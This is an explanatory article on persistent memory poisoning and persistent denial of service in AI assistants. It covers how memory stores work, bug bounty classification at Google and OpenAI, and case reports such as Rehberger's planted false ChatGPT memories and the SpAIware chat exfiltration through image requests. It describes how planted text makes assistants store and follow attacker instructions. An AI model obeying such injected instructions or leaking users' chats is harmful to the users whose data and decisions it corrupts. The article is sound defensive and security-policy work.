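# Persistent Manipulation and Persistent Denial of Service in AI Assistants

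## How an assistant carries information from one session to the next

Persistent manipulation and persistent denial of service are attacks on AI assistants that keep information between conversations. In both, an attacker changes something the assistant has stored for one person, and the change remains after the conversation ends. Persistent manipulation biases or misdirects later answers, while persistent denial of service disables the assistant, or one of its features, until someone repairs it.

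In a 2025 demonstration, a user asked a travel chatbot to read a web page about national parks. Hidden text on the page planted an instruction that the bot then loaded into every new chat. When the user came back days later to book a trip, the bot made the booking and, following that instruction, also sent the trip details to an attacker's server.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the demonstration in *When AI Remembers Too Much* (October 2025). The researchers built the bot themselves on Amazon Bedrock Agents, Amazon's service for making such assistants, and left its optional protections off. Amazon says that switching them on stops this attack. The demonstration therefore shows that the route exists, but not how well it works against a defended product.

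### A model keeps nothing between calls

The language model inside an assistant does not retain its previous answer. OpenAI's guide for developers describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the surrounding software must resend the earlier messages with the new one. The model receives them as a single text, up to a maximum length (the context window), and produces a continuation. OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers, so that the developer can send an identifier instead of the earlier messages, but the model still processes the earlier text as input every time.

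To carry information across sessions, the product saves some text and puts some of it in the model's context in a later chat. The model itself does not change. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W is the write function that turns the model's context into an update of the store, and R is the retrieval function that takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries. Anything that gets into the context, including a stranger's web page, can therefore influence what W writes to the store, and R typically returns entries without checking where they came from.

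Saved memories, summaries, old chats, settings and connected accounts all shape an assistant's later answers. Together, they make up a person's AI environment.

### What the products store

Details vary with product, plan and version, but the main kinds look like this:

| Stored state | Who can write to it | When the model gets it back | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved memories | The user, by asking; the model, on its own judgement | In later chats, often where the product finds them relevant | Usually a list, with edit and delete |
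| Automatic summaries | A model, after a session or in the background | At the start of new sessions, in Bedrock | Varies; ChatGPT shows a partial overview |
| Searchable stores | The product, as chats and notes accumulate | When the model runs a search | In Claude, a visible search step |
| Chat history | The user and the assistant, plus outside text the assistant pulls in | When an old chat looks relevant or the user asks for it | The chats themselves |
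| Custom instructions | The user, in settings | In ordinary chats, as standing guidance | The full text |
| Configuration files | The user, teammates, sometimes the model | Mostly at the start of a session | The full text, for anyone who opens the file |
| Integrations | Anyone who can send mail, an invitation or a shared file | When the assistant looks in the connected service | The items, but not always which one shaped an answer |

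Saved memories are the simplest kind. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 account of how ChatGPT's memory developed, dates them to April 2024 and says the system wrote them only during a conversation and only after strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember something. In a common design, the model outputs a structured request, known as a tool call, and the surrounding software carries it out by adding a line to the memory store. Claude saves individual topics during a chat, unprompted or on request, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Gemini users can type an entry into the settings or ask Gemini to save one during a chat, as Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains.

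The list of saved memories helps only users who look at it. Deleting a suspicious chat may not delete the memories saved from it, according to both OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's account of Claude.

Automatic summaries give the user even less control over what is remembered. When a Bedrock session closes or times out, a model summarises it, and the software inserts the summary into the system instructions of later sessions. System instructions are the standing text that tells the model how to behave, and models tend to give them more weight than ordinary messages. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has had a background process that synthesises memories from many past chats without anyone asking. The current version has a summary page where the user can make corrections, but OpenAI warns that the page may leave out details. The list of sources that can appear below an answer may also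 be incomplete.

With search, a stored passage stays out of the model's context until a query finds it. When a Claude user asks about an earlier discussion, the search appears in the chat as a tool call, and citations link to the old conversations. ChatGPT searches past chats only when it predicts that doing so will improve the answer.

Programming assistants also use files to carry information between sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, reads instruction files called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* distinguishes these files, which people write, from "auto memory", which Claude writes for itself. Both load at the start of every session, but auto memory loads only up to its first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. A team can share a project's CLAUDE.md through version control, so anyone who can get a change accepted into the project can also change what a colleague's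 assistant reads in later sessions. Anthropic describes both as context that shapes Claude's behaviour and leaves enforcement to separate settings.

Integrations do the most to increase the number of people who can write text that an assistant reads. Google lets users connect Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube history and saved search data. Anyone can email a stranger, so anyone can write some of the material that an assistant connected to Gmail reads. Disconnecting the account does not fully undo this, because information the assistant has already used can remain in past chats.

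### Why planted text can act as an instruction

Attackers usually reach an assistant through indirect prompt injection. They put instructions into something the assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or an invitation, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model follows that line as an instruction instead of treating it as part of the data to be scored.

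The title refers to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the form's contents as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix is possible for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and the developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's web page are all tokens in the same sequence.

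Developers can mark off the untrusted part with delimiters or labels, and can train the model to give it less authority. These measures help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that they do not create a hard security boundary, because the model still has to treat the labelled text as untrusted. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation based on the internals of the models it tested: they identify who is speaking largely from the style of the text, which can outweigh the label.

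This does not mean that every injection succeeds. David C expects developers to make attacks less likely and less damaging, and doubts only that they can fix prompt injection the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection. Amazon's claim about Bedrock's protections is compatible with this view, because a filter can stop a known attack without separating instructions from data in general.

False information can also enter an assistant's memory without any command to store it. A document might state a nonexistent company policy in a flat administrative tone, and an assistant with a standing rule to save useful information may store that statement because it looks useful. Dash and colleagues treat this as a separate class of attack. A filter that searches for suspicious commands would find nothing obvious to flag in this text.

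### The five steps of a persistent attack

A persistent attack has to get through five steps: entry, write, storage, recall and effect.

1. Entry: the attacker's text reaches the model. The victim in the travel case supplied the link, after the attacker had talked them into it. Microsoft's security researchers list three routes: links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in, hidden text in documents, emails or pages, and prompts that the user pastes in after being misled. Hidden text is indirect prompt injection in the strict sense. With a pre-filled link or a pasted prompt, the text arrives as the user's own message, and even a model that separated users from web pages perfectly would have no obvious reason to distrust it.

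2. Write: the content goes into the store. Dash and colleagues distinguish four triggers. The model may obey an explicit request to save something, or apply a standing rule to keep whatever seems relevant. It may condense a long conversation when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents (assistants that carry out tasks with tools) also turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. The travel bot's page aimed at the end-of-session summary, so the live answer about national parks looked entirely normal.

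3. Storage: the entry waits. The attacker need not do anything, and neither the model nor the user need come across the entry for weeks. Bedrock developers can set retention to as long as 365 days.

4. Recall: the product puts the entry back before the model. How often this happens is a design choice. Hermes, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, loads a snapshot of its memory into the system instructions at the start of each session. The other, OpenClaw, consults its memory only when the agent runs a search, so a planted entry may sit there and never surface.

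5. Effect: the model acts on the entry. It may recommend a particular company, leak data through a tool, or refuse to work, as when a planted memory left ChatGPT telling its user that it was under maintenance.

An attack fails if any one of these steps fails. The travel attack would have failed if a filter had blocked the link, if the summary had left out the planted instruction, or if the bot had had no tool for reaching outside addresses. Defenders therefore work at several points. Microsoft, for example, lists prompt filtering and user control over saved memories among its safeguards. Counting successful writes also overstates the harm if few entries are later recalled, so experiments need to measure writing and recall separately.

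### How this differs from a one-session injection

An ordinary prompt injection works only while it is in the model's context. If a hidden line in a web page skews an assistant's summary, the user can get rid of it by starting a new chat without that page. Memory poisoning, which plants attacker-chosen facts or instructions in an assistant's memory, needs only one successful write, because the product itself then adds the attacker's text to the model's context in later sessions.

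The delay makes the cause hard to find. The travel bot misbehaved days after it read the web page, when the user was asking about a flight, and nothing in the new conversation pointed back to the old one.

A persistent attack is not always worse than a brief one. An injection that empties a mailbox in a single session can do more damage than a memory that influences restaurant recommendations for a year. An attack can also persist without a memory feature. A hostile calendar invitation stays in the calendar, and an assistant may read it again whenever the user asks about that day. The assistant's memory is unchanged, but the attacker's text remains in the user's AI environment, and starting a new chat will not remove it.

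### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually sort harms under three properties of a system:

- Confidentiality: only people with permission can read the information.
- Integrity: only people with permission can change the information or the way the system behaves.
- Availability: people with permission can use the system when they need it.

The travel bot first lost integrity, when a stranger's instruction entered its memory, and then confidentiality, when it sent out the booking. A planted preference for one company's products damages integrity but may never expose anything secret. Persistent denial of service uses a loss of integrity to cause a loss of availability. The attacker makes a small change to the memory store, and the owner can no longer use the assistant.

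Persistent denial of service leaves one person's assistant broken in every new chat until someone finds and removes the stored entry, setting or message responsible. The attacker may have sent a single email months ago. The servers run normally, other customers notice nothing, and the provider's ordinary outage monitoring may never detect a fault. "Denial of service" more commonly refers to flooding, in which an attacker sends a server more traffic than it can handle. A flood typically blocks everyone who depends on that server, but the attacker has to keep it going, and service can recover once the traffic stops or the operator filters it out.

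## Why lasting changes are classed as security vulnerabilities

Many technology companies run bug bounties, which pay outside researchers who report flaws. Each company has to decide what counts as a flaw, and planted memories have been hard to classify. OpenAI closed a report about them in 2024 as a model safety issue. Google rated a similar report in 2025 as an abuse risk with low likelihood and low impact. Later that year, however, Google put both persistent manipulation and persistent denial of service on the list of AI flaws it pays researchers to report.

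### Google's two categories

Google opened its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) explained in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that the new programme would take over AI reports from an older abuse programme and cover both abuse and security under one set of rules. A report qualifies only if interaction with a language model or another generative system is integral to the problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. The reporter also has to verify the attack and explain the threat in plain language.

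Google calls persistent manipulation "context manipulation". To qualify, an attack must change the victim's AI environment in a repeatable, persistent and hidden way, and it must require little action from the victim. Google's example is an attack sent as a calendar invitation. The attacker needs only the victim's address, and the victim only has to use an assistant that reads the calendar.

Each condition excludes a different kind of report. The repeatability condition excludes attacks that worked once by luck, and the persistence condition excludes a hidden line that skews a single summary. A change that the assistant clearly announces to its user is hard to call hidden. The condition about the victim's actions excludes attacks that succeed only if the victim follows a long series of unusual steps.

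The other category, which Google calls "cross-user denial of service", requires a lasting effect on an AI product or feature in someone else's account. Flooding a server with traffic or breaking one's own assistant does not count. A planted memory that made an assistant refuse every request could plausibly fit both categories, but the researcher would not have to choose between them. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes Google as promising that one panel will review every reward and pay the highest amount available under either the abuse or the security table.

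The amounts depend on the product's tier. The flagship tier includes Search, the Gemini apps and core Workspace applications such as Gmail and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the remaining Workspace applications. A third tier covers most other products with AI features.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest reported base reward |
|---|---|---|
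| Rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products; $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Extracts private information without the victim's approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products; $10,000 in others |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting, hidden change to the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Disables an AI product or feature for someone else | Below $5,000; $100 in standard products |

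The figures for rogue actions and data theft come from SecurityWeek. The $5,000 figure for context manipulation has weaker support because it comes from a news aggregator's summary, Particle News' *Google launches dedicated AI bug bounty with rewards up to $30,000*. Bonuses for novelty and report quality can raise a single payment to $30,000.

Press accounts differ on the smallest reward. Briefly's *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* puts it at $500, while VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program* puts it at $100, for denial of service in standard products. Both could be right if $500 is the lowest reward for a flagship product.

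A more serious confusion concerns prompt injection, which the programme excludes only when it is direct, meaning that people type manipulative instructions into their own session. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both list prompt injection as excluded, alongside jailbreaks (attempts by users to talk a model out of its restrictions). Read literally, that would exclude most attacks on memory. But *Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by two Google employees, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo, for the 2026 DEF CON hacker conference, lists data theft and rogue actions "caused by indirect prompt injection" as covered. Particle News also reports that one of Google's own examples is an indirect injection that unlocks a smart lock.

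Google has not fully settled whether a lasting change is a security problem, even though it pays for reports of such changes. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists the programme's eight categories as S1, S2 and A1 to A6. S1 covers rogue actions. If the letters stand for security and abuse, as Google's two reward tables suggest, then data theft is presumably S2, and context manipulation and denial of service count as abuse. In their 2026 poster, Kotheimer and Di Bartolo still describe the programme as covering "security vulnerabilities and specific abuse risks". A planted memory might qualify as S1 if, for example, it made the assistant alter the victim's files, but the researcher would have to demonstrate this.

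### How the companies have ruled

Two years before the new programme, Google (2023) published its criteria for bug reports about AI products. They covered injections that are invisible to victims and change the state of the victim's account or assets. A saved memory is part of a person's account, so an invisible instruction that writes one seems to qualify. Jailbreaks and false answers in the researcher's own session were out of scope. Tampering with training data qualified only if the model's output then changed the state of a victim's account or data.

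In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that untrusted documents and images could make ChatGPT save false memories, and he reported this to OpenAI. However, OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue" and did not consider it a security vulnerability, according to *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. Rehberger objected that the attack damages the integrity of the user's stored memories and of every later conversation that draws on them.

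He then showed that a planted memory could also send a user's chats to an attacker. This time, the technology site BGR reports, OpenAI issued a partial fix that stopped attackers from using memories to send data out. The two responses suggest that OpenAI regarded the leak as a security problem, but not the false memory on its own. This is an inference, because Rehberger received no detailed reasons for the first decision.

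The security company Tenable had trouble getting OpenAI to consider its report of a flaw in ChatGPT's memory. Its researchers found that attackers could plant memories through comments on ordinary websites, and they rated the flaw as medium in severity. The timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* begins in December 2024 with a request for a security contact. OpenAI referred the researchers three times to its page on Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes for others, which Tenable said it could not use. Tenable then sent the full report to an address that an OpenAI employee confirmed was correct. It asked for a status update six times between January and March 2025, and the timeline records no answer. This is only Tenable's account, and it is better evidence of a breakdown in communication than of a decision about classification.

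Rehberger reported in December 2024 that a document could plant a memory in Gemini through delayed tool invocation, in which an injected instruction makes the assistant use a tool only after the user sends a later message. Google assessed this as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, according to Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*.

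That verdict rests on a distinction in Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which define a security vulnerability as a loophole that needs a fix. An abuse risk comes from a feature that works as designed but that people can misuse, so Google usually keeps the feature and adds protections around it. For example, an app might let people look up which of their contacts have accounts. The lookup is useful, but without a limit on how many contacts someone can check, spammers could use it to build a database of users.

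Google rated abuse reports high, medium or low on both probability and impact. A report rated high on both could earn up to $13,337, while one rated low on both received public credit but no money. The probability rating was lower if the attack had demanding prerequisites or the victim was likely to discover it. The impact rating depended on the potential harm and how many users were at risk.

A low probability for the Gemini attack is easy to defend by those standards, because the victim had to upload a hostile document, ask for a summary and then reply with one of the words the attacker had chosen. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved the memory. The low impact score is harder to assess. Only paying subscribers had the memory feature at the time, which limited the number of people at risk. Rehberger replied that the effect on one person could still be significant, since false information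 in memory can influence that person's later decisions. Risk across all users can be rated low even when the harm to a single victim is serious.

The same attack might also fall outside the newer category of context manipulation, because it needs several actions from the victim and the notice makes it less than fully hidden. An invitation that wrote a memory without those actions or a notice would fit the category much better. Google's 2025 rules therefore do not necessarily reverse its earlier decision.

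Other companies' policies also vary. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI problems specifically. Where policies took a position, 10 of 14 mentions of prompt injection put it in scope, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaking. The researchers counted policy entries and did not test how companies treat real reports. Their results still show that companies are fairly willing to accept reports of attacks on other people's systems and much less willing to accept reports of users misusing their own sessions.

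In March 2026 OpenAI created a second programme. OpenAI (2026) described its Safety Bug Bounty as a complement to its existing Security Bug Bounty, for problems that carry real risks of abuse or harm "even if they don’t meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It covers three main areas:

- Agentic risks: an attacker's text hijacks someone's agent so that it does something harmful or leaks sensitive data, or an OpenAI agent causes other plausible and material harm.
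- Proprietary information: a model or another flaw reveals OpenAI's confidential information, including information related to a model's reasoning.
- Account and platform integrity: someone evades account restrictions, defeats controls against automation or manipulates the signals that OpenAI uses to judge whether to trust an account.

For third-party injections, the behaviour must be reproducible at least 50% of the time. Flaws that let users reach data or functions beyond their permissions go to the Security Bug Bounty, and the two teams may pass reports to each other. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI runs private campaigns for some of them.

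The announcement has no category for planted memories. A memory that made ChatGPT's agent leak a mailbox would probably qualify as an agentic risk. A memory that made the assistant favour one brand of software is less certain to qualify, since it involves no leak and perhaps no action. It might still qualify because OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

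Several companies' replies to researchers that spring show how narrow the programmes can be. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) describes attacks that lead AI agents to fetch material an attacker controls. OpenAI answered in May that problems with the content of prompts and responses were "strictly out of scope" for both its programmes, unless they had a further security impact that it could verify directly. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, refused payment because its programme excludes requests for the AI to run untrusted instructions. Cline, which makes a coding assistant, acknowledged the risk and said it would consider warnings or other guardrails. None of these replies concerned memory specifically, but a researcher reporting a planted memory would face the same rules.

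### Two public catalogues of attacks

Two organisations outside the product companies list planted memories as a separate security threat. OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of software risks, included "Memory & Context Poisoning" as entry ASI06 in the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The entry covers hostile content in an agent's persistent memory, including conversation history, context shared by several agents, and databases from which an agent retrieves text. Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* distinguishes this entry from OWASP's older one for prompt injection, which describes an attack that ends with the session. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by a co-lead of ASI06, attributes the problem to agents carrying untrusted input forward as well as processing it.

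The other catalogue is ATLAS, in which the American research organisation MITRE records techniques for attacking AI systems. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* (entry AML.T0080) covers changes to an agent's context that persistently alter its behaviour, with one sub-technique for memory and another for earlier messages in the same thread. MITRE's *Memory* notes that an attacker can add memories by direct or indirect injection. A copy of the catalogue, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, places the technique under the attacker goal "Persistence", which in security means keeping a foothold in a system after the first intrusion. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) classifies the promotional memories that its researchers found under the same ATLAS entry.

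These entries show that security specialists regard memory poisoning as a recognisable attack, but they don't show whether a particular product has a vulnerability. MITRE also catalogues phishing as an attack technique, though a convincing fake email can succeed against an email program that has no bug. Calling a planted memory a vulnerability in Gemini or ChatGPT requires a further argument about what the product allowed to happen.

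### The argument for the security label

An account's memories, settings and stored chats belong to its user. The user may change them and has authorised the assistant to change some of them on the user's behalf. Someone who writes a web page or sends a calendar invitation has no such permission. If that person can still add, alter or delete an entry, the product has let an outsider change the user's data, which compromises integrity or availability.

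Piao and colleagues take what they call an outcome-oriented perspective, in which a command that leaks sensitive data reveals a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The same reasoning applies to a command that corrupts data.

Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. An assistant with permission to save memories becomes a confused deputy when a stranger's document makes it save one. The user granted that permission and gave the assistant the document to read, but neither act authorizes the stranger to save memories.

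The argument also explains why companies can accept memory attacks as vulnerabilities and still reject most jailbreaks. Someone who persuades a chatbot to swear has changed only their own session. Piao and colleagues report that Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks and added that a complete defence might be infeasible. An attacker who plants a memory, however, changes another person's account.

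A false memory is not necessarily a vulnerability. Without any attacker, an assistant may misunderstand its user and save the wrong birthday. It may also save a false claim that the user pasted in and asked it to remember. The user authorised that write, although someone else may have deceived them about the content. The case for calling a false memory a vulnerability is strongest when the user wanted the assistant only to read something, but it also changed its memory.

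### Four objections

Users can limit the damage by deleting the memory, but only after they notice a problem. BGR pointed out that ChatGPT users can inspect their memories, erase them or turn the feature off. ChatGPT displayed a "Memory updated" message in Rehberger's tests, and Gemini displayed a similar notice with a link to the saved entries, so an attentive user had a fair chance of catching either attack. A user who missed the notice would keep getting altered answers, and deleting the entry later would not undo a purchase made on bad advice.

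Embrace The Red also describes an injection that erased all of a user's memories, which deletion cannot repair. Even where deletion works, the attacker had no right to make the change. Easy repair is a good reason to rate a flaw as less severe, and Google already excludes many changes that a victim would quickly find, because it requires context manipulation to be hidden.

A flaw that allows lasting changes still counts as a vulnerability even though the victim usually has to do something first, such as open a document or ask for a summary. Cross-site request forgery is a close precedent in web security. A hostile page or link makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request the visitor never intended, such as a change to an account setting. The victim has to visit the page or click the link, but developers still treat the flaw as a vulnerability because visiting a page does not authorise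 its owner to change an account elsewhere.

How much the victim has to do can still affect the classification. In Tenable's scenario, the victim makes an ordinary request, asking ChatGPT to summarise an article on a popular site where an attacker has left a comment. OpenClaw, which makes an agent that users extend with add-on "skills", rejected one of the reports in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, arguing that the person running the agent had chosen to install the attacker's skill and that its security policy treats installed skills as trusted. Installing software normally gives it some authority, so this argument is stronger than it would be for a document someone had merely opened. It would be weaker if the agent had installed the skill without its user deliberately choosing to.

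A third difficulty is that the attacks work only some of the time. When Embrace The Red tried to plant memories through ChatGPT's web browsing, one technique worked at least two or three times and the other was "flaky". Piao and colleagues found five companies, including Meta, that excluded AI problems for lack of reproducibility.

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a success rate of 10%, twenty attempts give about an 88% chance that at least one will work. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a filter that stops one message will probably stop similar ones. But the attacker can also spread the attempts over many people. Ten thousand messages with a 10% success rate would plant about a thousand memories.

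An attack with that success rate would fall well short of OpenAI's 50% threshold. The threshold is also hard to apply to attacks with two stages. Suppose an attacker's text gets into memory in 70% of attempts, and a stored entry changes a later answer in 60% of tests. Each stage meets the threshold, but the whole attack works only 42% of the time, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which figure counts.

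A reproducibility threshold can help a company choose which reports to examine, because its staff have to reproduce a problem before they can fix it and a single odd answer may be an accident. But it is a poor test of whether a vulnerability exists, since a rare failure can still let a stranger change someone's data.

The hardest objection to answer is that the flaw lies in the model's behaviour. The model responded badly to a sentence, much as it might to a trick question. OpenAI implied something similar with its label "Model Safety Issue". Piao and colleagues report that seven companies excluded some AI problems as expected model behaviour, and that OpenAI said some "cannot be fixed directly". If nobody can fully separate instructions from data inside a model, as David C argued for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, there may be no specific bug for a security team to fix.

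The damage also depends on decisions outside the model. The product's designers chose to let the model write to a permanent store while it had a stranger's text in its context. They could require the user's approval before each write, or stop the model from using its memory tool once it has read untrusted material. Embrace The Red recommended both to OpenAI. Google already restricted sensitive tools when Gemini was processing untrusted data, but Embrace The Red's attack got around this by delaying the write until the user's next message. A flaw in enforcing such a restriction looks much more like a conventional security bug than a badly judged answer does.

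This reply works less well for plain false statements, such as an invented company policy, because a rule against following instructions in documents would not stop an assistant from saving them. An approval step could help, but the user might approve such a statement in good faith. The effect may also be only a slight bias in later advice. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report AI flaws, observes that many reward programmes exclude misinformation and bias, which are close to this effect. The security label fits best when an outsider's text makes the product exceed the permissions its user gave it. The label is harder to apply the more a case depends on whether the assistant treated a doubtful claim as true.

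### What changes with the label

The label affects who sees a report and what they do with it. Kotsovinos and Flynn ask users to report content problems through the feedback button in the product, which also records details such as the model version. Google's safety teams use those details to diagnose the model's behaviour and plan long-term training. A report to the reward programme goes to people who assess attacks. According to Google's older rules, abuse reports could take longer than others because reviewers had to consider how a real attacker would behave and what they would gain.

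These sorting rules have become more important as the number of reports has grown. ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) links changes in Google's other programmes to a wave of reports written with AI, and notes that the Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used software, paused submissions. A company receiving so many reports has good reason to reject any that seem to show only an odd model answer, but a real memory attack can look the same until someone opens a new chat and checks whether the change persists.

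Classification also affects the size of the reward. Under Google's current rules, a planted memory earns up to $5,000 if it counts as context manipulation, but could earn four times as much if it counts as a rogue action in a flagship product. Researchers therefore have a reason to develop a memory attack until it steals data or takes an action. Rehberger's experience with OpenAI suggests the same incentive, since the company acted after he had shown a leak. The drawback is that these rewards give less encouragement to people who find subtle manipulation.

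Of the 33 programmes that Piao and colleagues found with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. AI reports remain a small part of Google's reward payments. The company had paid a little over $430,000 for them by October 2025, two years after it first published criteria for such reports. It paid more than $17 million across all programmes in 2025 alone, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

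The label a company chooses also affects how it repairs the problem. If a planted memory is classed as a security vulnerability, engineers look for the specific path by which the outsider's text reached the memory store and close it. If it is classed as an abuse risk, they may keep the path but make it harder to exploit on a large scale. If it is classed as a content problem, they may address it in a later round of model training. But a company can fix a problem without classing it as a vulnerability. In its ticket for the Gemini report, Google left open the possibility that the product team would fix the problem anyway, and Embrace The Red believed that OpenAI had quietly strengthened ChatGPT's browsing tool without calling the memory problem a vulnerability.

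The last practical difference is in what researchers may publish and what users learn. Google requires researchers who want a reward to give reasonable notice before publishing, but does not try to control what they publish afterwards. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* describes this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers also need to know that a company will not sue them for testing its product. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of the policies that mentioned AI offered some protection of this kind, compared with 18% of the policies that did not mention AI.

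Security teams use the CVE list, a shared catalogue, to track known vulnerabilities. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* reports that OpenClaw does not think an attack consisting only of prompt injection merits an entry. To qualify, the attack must also bypass a separate control, such as an approval step or a sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach). An organisation that relies on CVE entries to learn about flaws in its software would receive no alert about an attack that OpenClaw had rejected on those grounds.

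## Case reports: false memories planted in assistants

Between May 2024 and June 2026, security researchers reported planting memories in ChatGPT, Gemini and a travel bot that Unit 42 built on Amazon Bedrock. Most of the researchers also showed how the planted memories affected later chats. None of the reports describes an attack on a real victim.

A demonstration of this kind proves that an attack was possible on the version and settings the researcher tested. It does not give a success rate, because a researcher can try many wordings and film the one that works without counting the failures. Companies also change their models and filters without notice, and several of these attacks led to fixes, so a video from 2024 is weak evidence about the same product now.

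### False facts in ChatGPT

Johann Rehberger tested ChatGPT's memory in May 2024, shortly after OpenAI introduced it and turned it on by default. ChatGPT used an internal tool to save memories, then added them to the end of the system instructions in later chats. Rehberger wanted to know whether a stranger's text could trigger the tool, and Embrace The Red describes three routes he tried.

The first attack used a Google Doc in which Rehberger had written a list of false facts and a request to remember them. OpenAI had just begun to let users refer to files in Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive during a chat. The user only had to refer to the document for ChatGPT to save each item on the list as a separate memory. An uploaded image also worked, and again the user only had to ask ChatGPT to analyse it.

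The planted facts were absurd enough to be easy to recognise. According to Digital Scholarship's *Hacker Plants False Memories in ChatGPT to Steal User Data in Perpetuity*, they described the user as a 102-year-old who lived in the Matrix and insisted that the Earth was flat. ChatGPT recalled and used these facts in a new conversation. Rehberger could add dozens of entries at once, and he recommended that OpenAI limit the number.

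Web browsing was harder to exploit. ChatGPT fetched Rehberger's page but at first refused to save anything from it. He suspected that a fixed rule blocked the memory tool once outside text had entered the chat. But ChatGPT sometimes saved a memory when the page contained a combined request for an image and a memory, so he concluded that the protection probably depended on a model's judgement. He found no comparable protection for documents or images.

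The user could find the false memories by clicking the "Memory updated" notice at the top of the answer, and could then delete them. Embrace The Red warns that ChatGPT sometimes called its tools at random, so a strange memory entry was not proof of an attack.

### A stored instruction that sent chats out

A false age does little harm by itself. In his next demonstration, Rehberger planted an instruction to send the user's conversations to an attacker. The attack, which he called SpAIware, combined the open memory tool with an older flaw in how ChatGPT displayed images.

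A chat app can show a picture from the web by requesting it from an address the model wrote. If the model adds the user's words to the end of that address, the request sends those words to whoever runs the server. Rehberger reported this leak in April 2023, and that December OpenAI introduced a check called url_safe, which determines whether an image or link is safe for the app to display. But the check ran on the user's side, so each app had to apply it. The web version applied it, but the iPhone app did not, and neither did the Android and macOS apps released in 2024, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

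Without memory, the leak stopped when the chat ended. In the new attack, the user asked ChatGPT on a Mac to look at an untrusted website or document, and text in it made ChatGPT save an instruction to memory to attach the user's data to an image request. Every later conversation loaded that instruction, so ChatGPT kept sending the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker's server. The image could be invisible, and a user who had missed the memory being saved would have had to open the list of memories to find the cause.

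In September 2024, OpenAI released version 1.2024.247 of the ChatGPT macOS app, which stopped attackers from collecting chats through image requests. According to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still make ChatGPT store arbitrary memories after the update, so an attacker could still plant a false fact or a lasting bias. Rehberger advised users to review their memories regularly or to use temporary chats, which do not draw on memory.

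Such evidence can go out of date quickly. According to the report, Rehberger's original wording stopped working in July 2024, before the official fix, and he had to find another for the final video.

He extended the idea at the Black Hat Europe conference, where he demonstrated a system in which compromised ChatGPT instances received new instructions from a central server over time, as Embrace The Red's *AI Domination* describes. An attacker therefore does not have to put every instruction in the planted memory. He also applied the attack to Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in assistant. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* reports that the assistant's memory tool saved new entries without the user's approval, so the weakness was not limited to OpenAI.

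### Getting past ChatGPT's internal barriers

OpenAI later separated outside text more strictly from the user's memories. The security companies Tenable and Radware each found ways around the separation.

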